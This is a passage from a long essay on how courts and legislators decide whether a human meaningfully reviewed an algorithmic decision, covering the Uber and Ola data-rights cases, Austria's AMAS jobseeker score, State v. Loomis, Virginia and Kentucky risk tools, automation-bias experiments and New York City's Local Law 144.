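The court found that Uber had not shown that its employees did more than approve whatever the software flagged, without finding that they had in fact approved everything. The protocols described a proper review, but the court wanted evidence that the review had taken place. This makes the company bear the consequences when evidence is missing, which seems right, because the drivers had no way of knowing what two people in Kraków had done with their files.

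The fourth driver lost. Nobody disputed Uber's statement that it had interviewed this driver before deactivating the account, and the court thought this made real human intervention plausible enough. So Article 22 of the GDPR applied to the same process for three drivers but not for the fourth. An interview is good evidence of human intervention because it can give the reviewer information that the software lacks, but it doesn't prove that the driver's answers could have changed the result. The judgment came eight months before SCHUFA, and under that case's "draws strongly" test, the fourth driver could have argued that the interviewer still relied heavily on the fraud flag.

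None of this depended on whether ERAF was AI. If people wrote its dozens of rules, the EU's AI Act probably does not cover it, even though the Act lists decisions to end someone's work as a high-risk use.

### Thousands of small decisions

The Court of Appeal decided two other cases that day, in which drivers had asked Uber and its competitor Ola how their systems matched drivers with passengers, set fares and estimated the likelihood of fraud. According to TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling*, the drivers' lawyer, Anton Ekker, listed five processes that the court treated as automated decisions under Article 22: assigning rides, calculating prices, rating drivers, calculating "fraud probability scores" and deactivating accounts for suspected fraud.

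For fares, the main question was whether pricing had the significant effect that Article 22 requires, since nobody could review the price of every ride. One fare that is a pound too low hardly matters, but the court considered the pricing system "taken as a whole". Because the system applies to every ride, its successive decisions determine what a driver earns. On this reasoning, a company can't avoid the law by splitting an important decision into many small ones.

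Uber and Ola therefore had to explain how the systems worked by disclosing the factors involved and their relative weight at an aggregate level, in enough detail for a driver to understand the reasons for a decision. The court rejected their claim that trade secrets justified withholding everything. In October 2023 a court ordered Uber to pay 584,000 euros for failing to comply with the April judgment on deactivated drivers, according to *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*, an entry in a database run by the EU agency Eurofound.

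The Court of Appeal limited the right to an explanation to solely automated decisions, relying on the English and French versions of the GDPR because the Dutch wording could cover more. In *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a note on the three judgments, Metikoš (2023) finds that argument weak because the English and French texts can also be read to include decisions in which a person has the final say but an algorithm plays a crucial supporting role. Metikoš hoped that a broader Austrian interpretation from 2020 would prevail, but Austria's Supreme Administrative Court rejected the broad approach in June 2026, in the case about the mail-order customer.

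The narrow reading gives companies a strong reason to have a person review the score. If the review is real, they do not have to explain what the software contributed, even if it contributed a great deal. The fourth Uber driver lost the information claim as well as the claim under Article 22. Article 86 of the AI Act has since filled part of this gap by giving people a right to an explanation of important decisions based on the output of a high-risk system, whether or not a person made the final decision. The right applies only if the system is AI.

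### Three groups of jobseekers

Austria's public employment service, the AMS, began developing a system in 2016 to estimate people's chances of finding work. The Arbeitsmarktchancen-Assistenzsystem (AMAS), or labour market opportunities assistance system, calculated the probability that a jobseeker would be employed for a certain number of days within a certain period. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), the country's Supreme Administrative Court, listed ten inputs:

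- age group, gender and country group
- education, health impairments and care responsibilities
- occupational group and previous career
- the regional labour market, and how long the person had been registered with the service

AMAS then put each person in one of three groups. PPC Land, a trade news site, describes what each group would receive:

| Estimated chances of finding work | Support |
|---|---|
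| High | Rapid placement in a job |
| Medium | Intensive support, with access to all services |
| Low | 90 to 95 percent of the support measures, but no expensive specialised training |

The service wanted to concentrate on people for whom its help would make the most difference. Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco explain in *Automated Decisions in Public Administration Processes* that it expected people with high chances to find work by themselves and people with low chances to struggle even with help. That is a reasonable way to spend a limited budget, but the score has to identify the right people. Because gender and care responsibilities were inputs, a mother could get a different score from a childless man with the same education and career. AMAS left out motivation, addiction, debts and housing, and recorded education in only three levels, the highest being a high school diploma.

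An adviser made the final classification, using the score as a starting point for a conversation with the jobseeker. The service piloted AMAS from the end of 2018 and planned to make it compulsory for advisers from 1 January 2021.

### Four rulings on the same system

The data protection authority prohibited AMAS on 16 August 2020, with effect from the day it was due to become compulsory, unless the service had a suitable legal basis by then. The authority considered that AMAS created new information about people by profiling them, which a statute would have to authorise expressly. It also considered AMAS an automated decision under Article 22. Internal guidelines gave advisers the final decision, but the authority did not regard them as binding and could not rule out that some decisions would rest on the score alone.

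The Federal Administrative Court annulled the ban on 18 December 2020. It held that existing law allowed the service to process these data and that Article 22 covered only decisions made without any human intervention. It found that the guidelines bound the service and required advisers to discuss the score with the jobseeker, record any disagreement and then decide. The authority had argued that shorter consultations would lead advisers to adopt the score routinely. The court replied that this concerned how the service supervised its staff, not whether the processing was lawful. It therefore assessed AMAS by the guidelines and did not examine what advisers did.

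On 21 December 2023, two weeks after the EU's Court of Justice ruled in SCHUFA, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof set the judgment aside. It agreed that the service had a general legal basis for processing the data, but held that calculating the score could itself be an automated decision if the score decisively determined someone's group and this had a significant effect on them. An adviser's right to make the final classification did not rule that out, since a loan officer also made the final decision in SCHUFA.

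The Verwaltungsgerichtshof also distinguished between a classification that rests exclusively on AMAS and one in which AMAS is decisive. Guidelines and training might show that the classification did not rest exclusively on AMAS, but an adviser could think about every case, as instructed, and still be guided mainly by the score. The lower court had made no findings about what other factors advisers considered, how much weight these had, or how advisers were supposed to use the result, so the case went back for a new hearing.

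Those missing facts mattered because Article 22 prohibited AMAS if it was decisive, unless a law authorised it with proper safeguards. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof found no such provision in the employment service's statute.

### What persuaded the court in 2025

On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court cleared AMAS again, in decision W256 2235360-1/36E. This time it examined how advisers were meant to work with the system. It concluded that their part was substantive and that AMAS was not decisive. Much of the evidence, as PPC Land reports it, concerned the advisers' instructions and the controls on them:

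| Evidence | Why it helped the service | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| An adviser always interviewed the jobseeker before settling the group. | The adviser could learn about things AMAS ignored, such as debts or housing. | The score was the starting point for the conversation, so it may already have shaped the adviser's view. |
| Advisers received training in making their own assessment. | They knew what the software left out. | Training shows what advisers should do. |
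| Advisers could depart from the score, and had to if their own assessment differed. The software could not overwrite a correction. | They had the authority to reach another result. | Departing from the score takes time and a reason. Accepting it takes neither. |
| Advisers could see an explanation of each classification and ask a specialist in their regional office to check it. | They could test a score that looked wrong. | This helps only when an adviser already has doubts. |
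| The service monitored how often advisers changed the result. | Managers could step in if someone always accepted the score. | Managers must decide how few changes are too few. |
| Advisers recorded disagreements with jobseekers, and each office had an ombudsman. | Jobseekers could object. | A jobseeker has to realise that the classification matters. |

These safeguards are better than any Uber could prove it had. The duty to depart from the score is especially useful because it gives the adviser a reason to disagree, whereas a mere power to do so might go unused. The Dutch data protection authority took a similar view in draft guidance in March 2025, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*. The draft requires reviewers to have real authority to overrule the algorithm and to use it when a case calls for it.

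Still, most of the evidence was about how the process was designed. The data protection authority had cited expert reports that people tend to adopt an algorithm's recommendations without exercising their own discretion, a tendency researchers have tested in experiments. The court answered that it saw "no indications" that advisers would treat the score as decisive despite the guidelines and controls.

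The two courts differed most in how they treated missing evidence about daily practice. The Amsterdam court counted it against Uber, while the Vienna court counted the lack of evidence that advisers deferred to the score in favour of the employment service. This was partly because the Austrian service had offered much more evidence than Uber. But the GDPR requires whoever is responsible for the processing to be able to show that it complies, so the Amsterdam approach is more faithful to the law on this point.

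Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) records that the court did not allow an ordinary appeal, though the authority could still file an extraordinary one.

### How often advisers changed the result

How often advisers moved people to a different group during the pilot would seem to show whether they routinely accepted the assigned groups. PPC Land's account of the ruling describes the monitoring of changes but gives no rate. Without that rate, the monitoring shows that the service could detect routine acceptance, but not that routine acceptance was rare.

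Even a published rate would need careful interpretation. Imagine that advisers see 1,000 jobseekers and move 40 of them to another group, a rate of 4 percent. As with a log of recruiters' decisions, such a low rate could reflect either deference or independent agreement. The service could tell the difference by asking advisers to write down a group after the interview and before the score appears:

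| | Advisers who defer | Advisers who mostly agree |
|---|---|---|
| Disagree with the software before seeing its result | 200 | 50 |
| Disagree after seeing its result | 40 | 40 |
| People whose group changed to match the software | at least 160 | at least 10 |

The final rate is the same in both columns, but the software changed the result for at least 160 people in the first and at most 50 in the second. Some of those 160 changes may have been improvements, because an adviser can learn from a good prediction, but the legal question is only whether the score determined the outcome. Such a trial would have been easy to run during the pilot, since advisers were already interviewing everyone, and would have answered the Verwaltungsgerichtshof's question much better than a description of the training.

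A disagreement rate of zero is harder to defend. AMAS left out motivation, housing and any education beyond a high school diploma, so advisers who considered these should have disagreed with it at least sometimes.

### What the test costs

A test based on what reviewers do is fairer than one based on job titles, but it is slow to apply. The AMAS dispute took five years from the ban to the clearance. During that time the service never introduced the compulsory version, which the final ruling found would have been lawful. In the Uber case, the delay affected the drivers instead. According to Uber, they lost their accounts between 2018 and 2020, but it took until 2023 for a court to hold that the company had broken the law.

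The answer can also change when working practices do. The Austrian court cleared a system in which advisers had time for an interview and managers watched for routine acceptance of the score. If the service halved the length of appointments, advisers might begin to rely on the score even though the software and guidelines stayed the same, and someone would have to examine the practice again. A company selling similar software abroad could learn little from the ruling about its own product, because the ruling depends on how the Austrian service organised its staff.

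A regulator could reduce these costs by requiring a log from the start that includes the view each reviewer formed before seeing the score. With such a log, Uber might have won, or might have seen that its process was not working. Keeping the log would burden a small employer, but much less than several years in court would.

### People who never reach a reviewer

Careful review does not help people whose cases never reach the reviewer. In *Is That Your Final Decision?* (2021), an article on Article 22 and decisions with several stages, Reuben Binns and Michael Veale point out that a process can have adequate human input in general while software alone decides for some of the people in it. An earlier automated step can also rule out some outcomes before a person is involved, so looking only at the last step can be misleading.

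The hiring tool does this if it rejects every applicant who scores below 70. If 700 of 1,000 applicants score below 70 and a recruiter spends half an hour on each of the other 300 files, the employer can truthfully report 150 hours of human review. But no one reviewed the 700 rejected files, so each of those applicants received a solely automated decision.

The outcome is less clear if the tool only ranks the applicants. The recruiter reads from the top and stops after finding twenty people to interview, perhaps at file 90. The applicant at position 600 gets no interview, but neither the recruiter nor the software has formally rejected anyone. A court that looked for a human conclusion, as the Australian majority did in *Pintarich*, would find no decision about this applicant. A court following *SCHUFA* could treat the ranking as the decision, because it determined which files the recruiter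 opened.

Uber's suspensions raised the same problem, except that the consequence came first and a person was involved only afterwards. On 21 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority announced a fine of 824,990,000 euros on Uber for conduct between 2018 and 2022. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French authority that had received the original complaint, describes the findings. Software temporarily deactivated drivers it had flagged for suspected fraud, and it deactivated drivers with low customer ratings both temporarily and permanently, with no human intervention.

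Uber is appealing. It told Reuters that the suspensions were usually brief and that it had never automated a permanent deactivation (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). It also called the fine disproportionate, because only 126 drivers in Europe had lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. Whether Uber automated permanent deactivations is a question of fact that the appeal may resolve. The argument about brief suspensions is weaker, because a driver earns nothing through the app from the moment the software blocks the account. If a person looks at the case only after that, the review works like an appeal against a decision the software has already made. It is fair to ask how long a suspension must last to have a significant effect, but a short one would be enough for a driver who lives from week to week.

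### The UK's statutory test

The UK has put the Amsterdam court's question into legislation. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if no human is meaningfully involved in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision.

That last instruction is helpful because it covers what the software contributed as well as what the reviewer did. In the AMAS case, it would lead a court to ask how much of the classification came from the score, even if every adviser held a proper interview. But the Act doesn't specify how much profiling is too much or list the kinds of evidence the Dutch and Austrian judges relied on. Ministers can add detail by regulation. Until they do, a company has to predict how a court will weigh an interview against a score, as Uber had to.

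The Act also made the answer less important. In the EU, a solely automated decision with significant effects is unlawful unless an exception applies. In the UK, it is now generally lawful if the company tells the person about it and lets them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The UK keeps the stricter approach for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health data, so that approach would cover a British version of AMAS. A British driver deactivated by software would usually have to rely on the safeguards.

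In 2023 James Farrar of Worker Info Exchange, the group that brought the Uber and Ola cases, called the victory bittersweet because the UK government was already planning to remove the protections that British drivers had just won. His judgment may be too harsh on the Act that eventually passed, which would have given the drivers a right to human review after the decision, something Uber had denied them. But they would have lost the rule that a company must have a lawful exception before it lets software dismiss anyone.

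### Systems that "take or support" decisions

Under the EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024, which concerns people who work through digital platforms such as Uber, the degree of human involvement doesn't matter for most purposes. The directive's definition of automated decision-making systems covers those that "take or support" decisions significantly affecting these workers, including decisions on recruitment, access to work, earnings and the suspension or closing of an account. "Support" is among the broader role tests. The definition also doesn't mention AI, so a program like ERAF that applies dozens of fixed rules would qualify.

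Under this definition, an interview would not have removed the fourth Uber driver's right to information. Platforms must tell workers about the systems they use, including those that only support a decision, and explain individual decisions on request. Whoever oversees the systems must have the competence, training and authority to override them, and the platform may not dismiss or punish that person for doing so. That protection is relevant to the evidence in both court cases, because a reviewer who fears the consequences of disagreeing with the software will probably not disagree often.

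The directive also requires a human being to take the most serious decisions, which are those to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account. This would prohibit the automatic suspensions for which the Dutch authority fined Uber, however brief they were. But an employee who clicks "approve" on each suspension has formally taken the decision, so a court would have to examine what the employee knew and did, as the Amsterdam court had to. The duties to inform and explain no longer depend on the answer, however, so a driver can find out what the software contributed before arguing about the employee's role.

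This broad definition is easier to adopt for platforms than for the economy as a whole. A platform assigns, prices and rates nearly all its work by software, so the definition covers few harmless tools. If it applied to every employer, "support" could cover even a recruiter's calendar, unless the law also excluded tools with no significant effect. The directive covers neither AMAS nor an ordinary employer's hiring tool.

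Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. In a state that missed the deadline, a driver generally can't enforce the directive against a private company. Article 22 remains the main protection there, and what the reviewer did still has to be proved.

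## Risk scores in sentencing, and experiments on how people use scores

The Austrian employment service could at least show a court its guidelines and training records. In *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 Wisconsin case about a secret risk score, the main evidence of how much the score had influenced the sentence was the judge's own account.

### The score in Eric Loomis's file

Prosecutors charged Eric Loomis with five offences and alleged that he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in the shooting and pleaded guilty to two of the lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included an assessment from COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending from a person's criminal file and an interview. The assessment gave him three scores on a scale of one to ten, all of them high. The judge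 ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment.

The opinion, published by FindLaw as *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, explains that Northpointe, the developer of COMPAS, kept the software's weights as a trade secret. Loomis could check the 21 questions and answers about his record, but not how the software had turned them into scores. The state and his lawyers disagreed about what COMPAS did with his gender. Loomis argued that using the score violated his right to due process.

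The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected the argument without a dissent. It held that a judge may consider a COMPAS score but may not use it to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The score also may not be "the determinative factor" in deciding whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community, and the judge must explain other factors that independently support the sentence. Any report containing a score must carry five warnings:

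- The developer has kept the weights secret.
- The scores identify high-risk groups, not particular high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have asked whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk.
- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin.
- The developer did not design it for sentencing.

### How little "not determinative" requires

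"Not determinative" is a role test, although the court used it to limit how a judge may use a tool, not to define which tools a law covers. It is one of the narrower role tests, because a score can matter a good deal without settling the outcome.

The test is also easy to pass. After Loomis challenged the sentence, the trial judge said that it "would have been exactly the same" without COMPAS. The Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted this and concluded that the judge had given the score "little or no weight", although at sentencing he had told Loomis that COMPAS identified him as a high risk to the community. Defendants there must prove by clear and convincing evidence that a judge relied on an improper factor. It is hard to see what evidence Loomis could have found, since only the judge knew how he had reasoned. The judge may well have been right. Loomis's lawyer conceded that he would not have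 challenged the same sentence if nobody had mentioned COMPAS.

The requirement of independent reasons adds less than it seems to, because COMPAS relies largely on criminal history, which a judge can also cite as the independent reason. A judge who followed the score blindly could therefore write the same explanation as one who ignored it.

Two justices wrote separately about this weakness. Chief Justice Roggensack said that judges may "consider" a score but not "rely" on it, though the difference lies mostly in the judge's own thinking. Justice Abrahamson wanted judges to assess the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record, which would give an appeal court something to examine. She also criticised her colleagues for refusing a brief from Northpointe even though they plainly did not understand how COMPAS worked.

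The law professor Christopher Slobogin doubted that judges could obey the ruling. He told ProPublica, in a report that Urban Milwaukee republished as *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*, that a high score will, other things being equal, make a minimum sentence much less likely. Some researchers had already begun to test that prediction.

### Virginia: a tick in a box

Virginia introduced a risk score in July 2002 for people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offences who would otherwise go to jail or prison under the sentencing guidelines. The state wanted to divert a quarter of them to probation or another lighter punishment. The tool was a points table in which being under 30 added 13 points and five or more previous spells in jail or prison added 9. If the total fell below a cutoff, a box on the cover sheet marked the defendant as recommended for an alternative punishment. Judges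 could ignore the recommendation.

*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared defendants just below the cutoff with those just above it. These defendants are very similar apart from a point or two on the worksheet, so a sudden change in sentences at the cutoff is good evidence that the recommendation caused it. Defendants just below the cutoff were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. Prosecutors probably account for part of these differences, because they also see the worksheet and most cases end in plea deals.

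But judges followed only 44 percent of the recommendations to divert. A lawyer for the state could rightly argue from that figure that the tool was merely advisory, and a defendant just above the line could rightly argue from the 23 percent that it was more than that.

The overall incarceration rate for eligible defendants did not change, but sentences rose by about 10 percent for the fifth of defendants with the highest predicted scores and fell by about 7 percent for the lowest fifth. The overall rate alone therefore would not show the tool's effect. The tool did not reduce reoffending, partly because judges were often lenient with young defendants, whom it rated as risky. Judges differed in how strongly they responded to the scores, and racial disparities grew in the courts that responded most.

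Virginia has since revised the tool, and judges appeared to use it less over time. The journal version of the study, published in 2024, similarly found that judges responded to the scores and exercised a great deal of discretion, with no detectable gain in public safety.

### Kentucky: the same score with advice attached

Virginia introduced the score and the recommendation together, so the study could not separate their effects. Kentucky's courts added the recommendation later. Judges setting bail there already received a prediction of whether a defendant would be rearrested or miss a court date. In June 2011 they also began to receive a recommendation not to require money bail from defendants with low or moderate scores, which were still calculated the same way.

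Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, reasoned that if judges used the tool only for information, the recommendation should not have changed their decisions. She compared low- and moderate-risk cases, which began to receive the recommendation, with high-risk cases, which did not. The share of decisions without money bail rose by 10 to 15 percentage points in the first group relative to the second. For cases near the cutoff, she estimated the increase at about 50 percent in the 2024 version and at 30 to 40 percent in the latest version.

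Albright's explanation is that a judge who follows a recommendation shares the blame with whoever wrote it if a released defendant commits a violent crime. The data fit this explanation but do not prove it. Judges with more Black defendants responded less to the recommendations, so Black defendants benefited less from them than white defendants with the same scores.

The size of the effect depends on which outcome is measured. An earlier brief by Stevenson and Doleac (2018) found that the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released from jail rose only from 63 to 67 percent. It would have risen by 37 points if judges had always followed the advice. A judge can waive money bail and still impose other conditions, and a defendant who owes bail may be able to pay it. A law that depends on whether software "influenced the decision" therefore needs to specify which decision.

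Companies often argue that their software is only one input among many. Albright discusses a healthcare company that defended an algorithm this way after researchers found that it referred fewer Black patients to extra care than equally sick white patients. Kentucky's judges also had many other facts, but the recommendation still changed their decisions.

Later research suggests that a tool's influence can vary over time even for the same judge. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, a study of bail judges in competitive partisan elections, found that just before the vote, judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants. Their release decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards. A court's answer about the tool's role might therefore depend on how close to an election it examined that role.

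### Choosing applicants with a biased adviser

Hiring tools raise the same issue, and experiments let researchers control the advice people receive. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, recruited people online to screen applicants for 16 jobs, from housekeeper to nurse practitioner. After exclusions, they analysed 1,526 decisions by 528 people. For each job, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and pick three candidates to interview. Four of the candidates were equally qualified, two of them white and two Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was unqualified, and the researchers discarded any trial in which a participant chose him.

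Participants made one choice without advice and three with recommendations from a simulated AI. The neutral version recommended one candidate from each group. The moderately biased version favoured one group about as much as real language models had in the researchers' tests on CVs, and the severely biased version recommended only one group. Some participants saw bias that matched common racial stereotypes, and others saw the reverse. The table gives the results for high-status jobs, estimated with the researchers' statistical model.

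| AI's advice | Share of recommendations favouring white candidates | Probability that a participant chose mostly white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias towards non-white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias towards non-white candidates | 0% | 9% |

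Participants followed moderate bias almost exactly and resisted severe bias only a little. Reviewers are therefore most likely to catch glaring errors, which a vendor would probably have caught already.

Participants' statements about the AI were a poor guide to their choices. People who rated the recommendations as poor were still 44.6 percent less likely to favour white candidates for high-status jobs when the AI recommended only non-white ones. People who called the recommendations unimportant hardly changed their choices when severe bias matched the stereotypes, but changed them by 49.3 percent on average when it ran against the stereotypes. These results do not show that the judge in *Loomis* was mistaken about his own reasoning, but they are a reason not to treat a decision-maker's account of their reasoning as conclusive.

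Following the advice may be harder at work than it was in the experiment. The candidates were equally good, so accepting a recommendation never meant choosing a worse one, and the participants had no stake in who got the job. But hiring experience made no significant difference, and real shortlists often contain several people who are hard to separate. Participants who first took a test of their unconscious associations were about 13 percent more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the stereotype, though the individual comparisons were not statistically significant.

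In the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), lead author Kyra Wilson cites a survey in which 80 percent of organisations using AI hiring tools said they did not reject applicants without human review. If a law covered only decisions made solely by AI, all of those organisations could claim to be exempt.

### Doctors, citations and language models

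Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's output without weighing other evidence. The best recent experiments suggest a less uniform pattern, in which people weigh the output but let its appearance influence them too much.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians in dermatology to answer 16 questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw a language model's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. They switched to the model's answer 64.3 percent of the time when they were wrong and it was right, and kept their own answer 64.6 percent of the time when they were right and it was wrong.

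Those two similar figures leave out a large difference in how physicians responded to wrong answers. When physicians thought no source supported the model's wrong answer, they resisted it in 23 of 25 cases. When at least one source seemed to support it, they resisted it in only 8 of 23. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random, so the wrong answers with plausible sources may have come from harder questions. The model, Llama 4 Scout, is also well behind the best current ones, so we can infer little about newer tools from its error rate. But physicians would probably still respond in a similar way to a wrong answer with a convincing source.

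*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a preregistered experiment published in November, looked more directly at presentation. The AI's advice was correct in 75 percent of trials. Participants overrode it in 30.5 percent, but about two-thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice. Compared with the plainest display, the richest made participants more compliant but no better at telling good advice from bad. They followed correct advice more often (77.4 against 67.8 percent) but caught fewer mistakes (35.4 against 43.8 percent).

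A vendor can therefore change how much its product influences people without changing the model, by adding a source, an explanation or a recommended action. A contract that calls the product "decision support" or "advisory" would not reflect the change. A company also can't determine the tool's role from its recruiters' job descriptions, because the same output may strongly influence one recruiter and have no effect on another. A legal definition can either require the influence to be measured or presume it from the kind of output the software produces.

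### Measuring what a score changes

The change rate is how often a decision would have been different if the score had been different or absent. It is a more useful measure than the agreement rate, which is the share of decisions that match the software's advice. As in the Austrian case, the agreement rate cannot show whether people deferred to the software or independently reached the same decision.

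Field trials are a good way to estimate how much seeing a risk assessment changes how often judges agree with it, and courts have already used them. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), staff in Dane County, Wisconsin, numbered cases in order of arrival and gave the judge an assessment only if the last digit was even. *Triage Score* (2026) uses a similar trial in four Utah counties. The cases without an assessment show how often judges agree with it anyway, and the difference between the two groups of cases shows the effect of seeing it.

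An employer could do the same by hiding the score on half its files. Suppose recruiters make the choice the score favours in 90 percent of cases when they can see it and in 84 percent when they can't. The difference shows that the score changed at least 60 decisions in every 1,000. That still affects a lot of people, but it is much less than the rubber-stamping that the 90 percent agreement rate alone would suggest.

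Virginia's method does not require an experiment. If a hiring tool has a pass mark, the employer or a regulator can compare applicants just above it with those just below, using data the employer already holds. If the pass mark is 70, for example, and applicants who score 69 get far fewer interviews than those who score 70, that would be strong evidence that the score affects who gets interviewed.

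These measures can mislead. A total can stay flat while the score lengthens some sentences and shortens others, as happened in Virginia. The choice of denominator also matters. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, there were 219 answers on which either the physician or the model was right and the other wrong. The physicians switched to the model's answer in 127 of them, which is 17 percent of all 736 answers but 58 percent of the disputed ones. A company would naturally report the first figure. The second is more informative about what happens to a person whose case the software got wrong, because that person depends on the reviewer's willingness to disagree.

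The change rate can also be low because the score and the recruiters would pick nearly the same people, even if the recruiters would always follow the score. The measure would then show a small influence until the vendor updated the model and the two diverged. And a comparison among files that recruiters have read cannot detect how a ranking influenced which files they opened.

Small employers have too few applicants to measure how a score changes their decisions. If about half of applicants get an interview, reliably detecting a six-percentage-point effect like Virginia's takes roughly 1,100 files reviewed with the score and 1,100 without. A firm that hires ten people a year cannot collect that many, but a vendor can by pooling data from many customers.

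### Presuming influence

This is a reason for the law to presume that software influences a decision if it gives a reviewer a score, rank or recommendation about a person, unless the company can show by measurement that it doesn't. The European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems already lean toward this approach. Legislators in Colorado and California have also had to decide how much influence is enough for a system to be regulated.

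The evidence for the presumption is strongest for recommendations and pass marks. Kentucky's judges already had the scores when the added advice changed their decisions, which suggests that a score alone has less influence. If the presumption covered only software that recommends an action, a vendor could avoid it by deleting the word "reject" and printing low scores in red, and recruiters would still understand what was meant. Covering scores and ranks as well would prevent this, but it would also include some that nobody follows.

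That drawback seems acceptable. An employer that believes its recruiters ignore the score can test this by hiding it. If their decisions don't change, the employer loses little by leaving the score off.

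## New York City's law on hiring tools

New York City's law on hiring software applies to a tool only if the employer gives its score enough weight, and usually only the employer knows how much weight the score gets. The City Council passed Local Law 144 in November 2021, and the city has enforced it since July 2023. An employer may use an "automated employment decision tool" only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The employer must also tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

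The audit compares how different groups fare. In the city's own example, 667 of 1,390 men (48 percent) and 555 of 1,181 women (47 percent) get through a screening. The women's "impact ratio" is their rate divided by the men's, or 0.979. Auditors make the same comparison for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of race and sex. The law doesn't prohibit a tool with a low ratio. But US discrimination law often treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, so publishing one may help someone sue the employer.

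### A definition in three parts

The definition in the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) combines a technical part, an output part and a role test. A tool must meet all three:

1. It is a computational process "derived from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics, or artificial intelligence".
2. It issues a "simplified output", such as a score, classification or recommendation.
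3. The employer uses that output "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" about whom to hire or promote.

The employment law firm Littler called this scope broad. In 2023 the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, adopted a rule that defines the terms more precisely.

For the technical part, the rule requires a technique that produces a prediction or classification. A computer must "at least in part" identify the inputs, their relative importance and any other parameters, in order to improve accuracy. The hiring manager's points table fails this test because a person chose both the factors and the points. A logistic regression probably passes, since a computer finds its weights and the law names statistical modelling. An employer would have a weak defence in arguing that a person picked the regression's inputs, because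 the computer's role need only be "at least in part". So a simple statistical score is more likely to count as a regulated tool in New York than under the European Commission's guidance on the AI Act.

A draft of the rule covered only tools that had undergone cross-validation, which means testing a model on data held back from its training. Crowell & Moring's *Artificial Intelligence in Employment* (2023) reports that speakers at a public hearing in January 2023 objected that a vendor could escape the law by skipping this step. The final rule dropped the requirement.

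The city went the other way on the role test. Under the rule, an output substantially assists or replaces a decision in only three situations:

- The employer relies on the output alone.
- The employer uses the output as one of several criteria and gives it more weight than any other.
- The employer uses the output to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including a person's judgment.

The department's first draft also covered outputs that modify a human decision. The revised draft dropped this, and despite many objections at the January hearing, the final rule did not restore it. If a recruiter lowered an applicant's rating from 8 to 6 out of 10 after seeing a poor score from a hiring tool, the first draft might have covered the tool. Under the final rule, the employer can argue that the tool is not covered because the recruiter considered the score without giving it the most weight.

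The rule is therefore narrower than the words it interprets, since in ordinary English the second most important factor in a decision can substantially assist it. According to Gibson Dunn's *10 Ways NYC AI Discrimination Rules May Affect Employers*, the definition appears to let employers use a tool without a bias audit if their use falls outside the three situations.

### Forty percent and thirty percent

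In the second situation, the rule covers a tool if its score has more weight than any other criterion. Suppose an employer takes a weighted average of three ratings for each applicant, all on a scale from 0 to 100. They are the software's score and a recruiter's ratings of an interview and a work sample. The rule covers the tool if the score counts for 40 percent and the others for 30 percent each, but not if the score counts for 30 percent and the others for 35 percent each.

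A software score weighted at 30 percent can still change how applicants rank. A 20-point lead in that score adds 6 points to an applicant's total, enough to outrank someone who did 17 points better on the interview and equally well on the work sample. When the recruiter rates two people about the same, the software's score will usually determine which of them ranks higher.

How often this happens depends on how widely each set of ratings varies. If the recruiter gives nearly everyone between 60 and 70 while the software's scores span the whole scale, the software's score largely determines the ranking, whatever its official weight. The table shows how often, of two randomly chosen applicants, the one with the better software score also gets the better total. We assume that the three ratings are unrelated to each other and follow a bell curve. If the software's score had no influence on the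 total, the figure would be 50 percent.

| How widely the software's scores vary, compared with each of the recruiter's ratings | Score 40%, others 30% each (covered) | Score 30%, others 35% each (not covered) |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter as much | 57% | 55% |
| The same | 74% | 67% |
| Four times as much | 92% | 88% |

Crossing the legal line makes much less difference than changing how widely the scores vary. The rule covers a tool that barely affects the ranking (57 percent) but excludes one that nearly determines it (88 percent).

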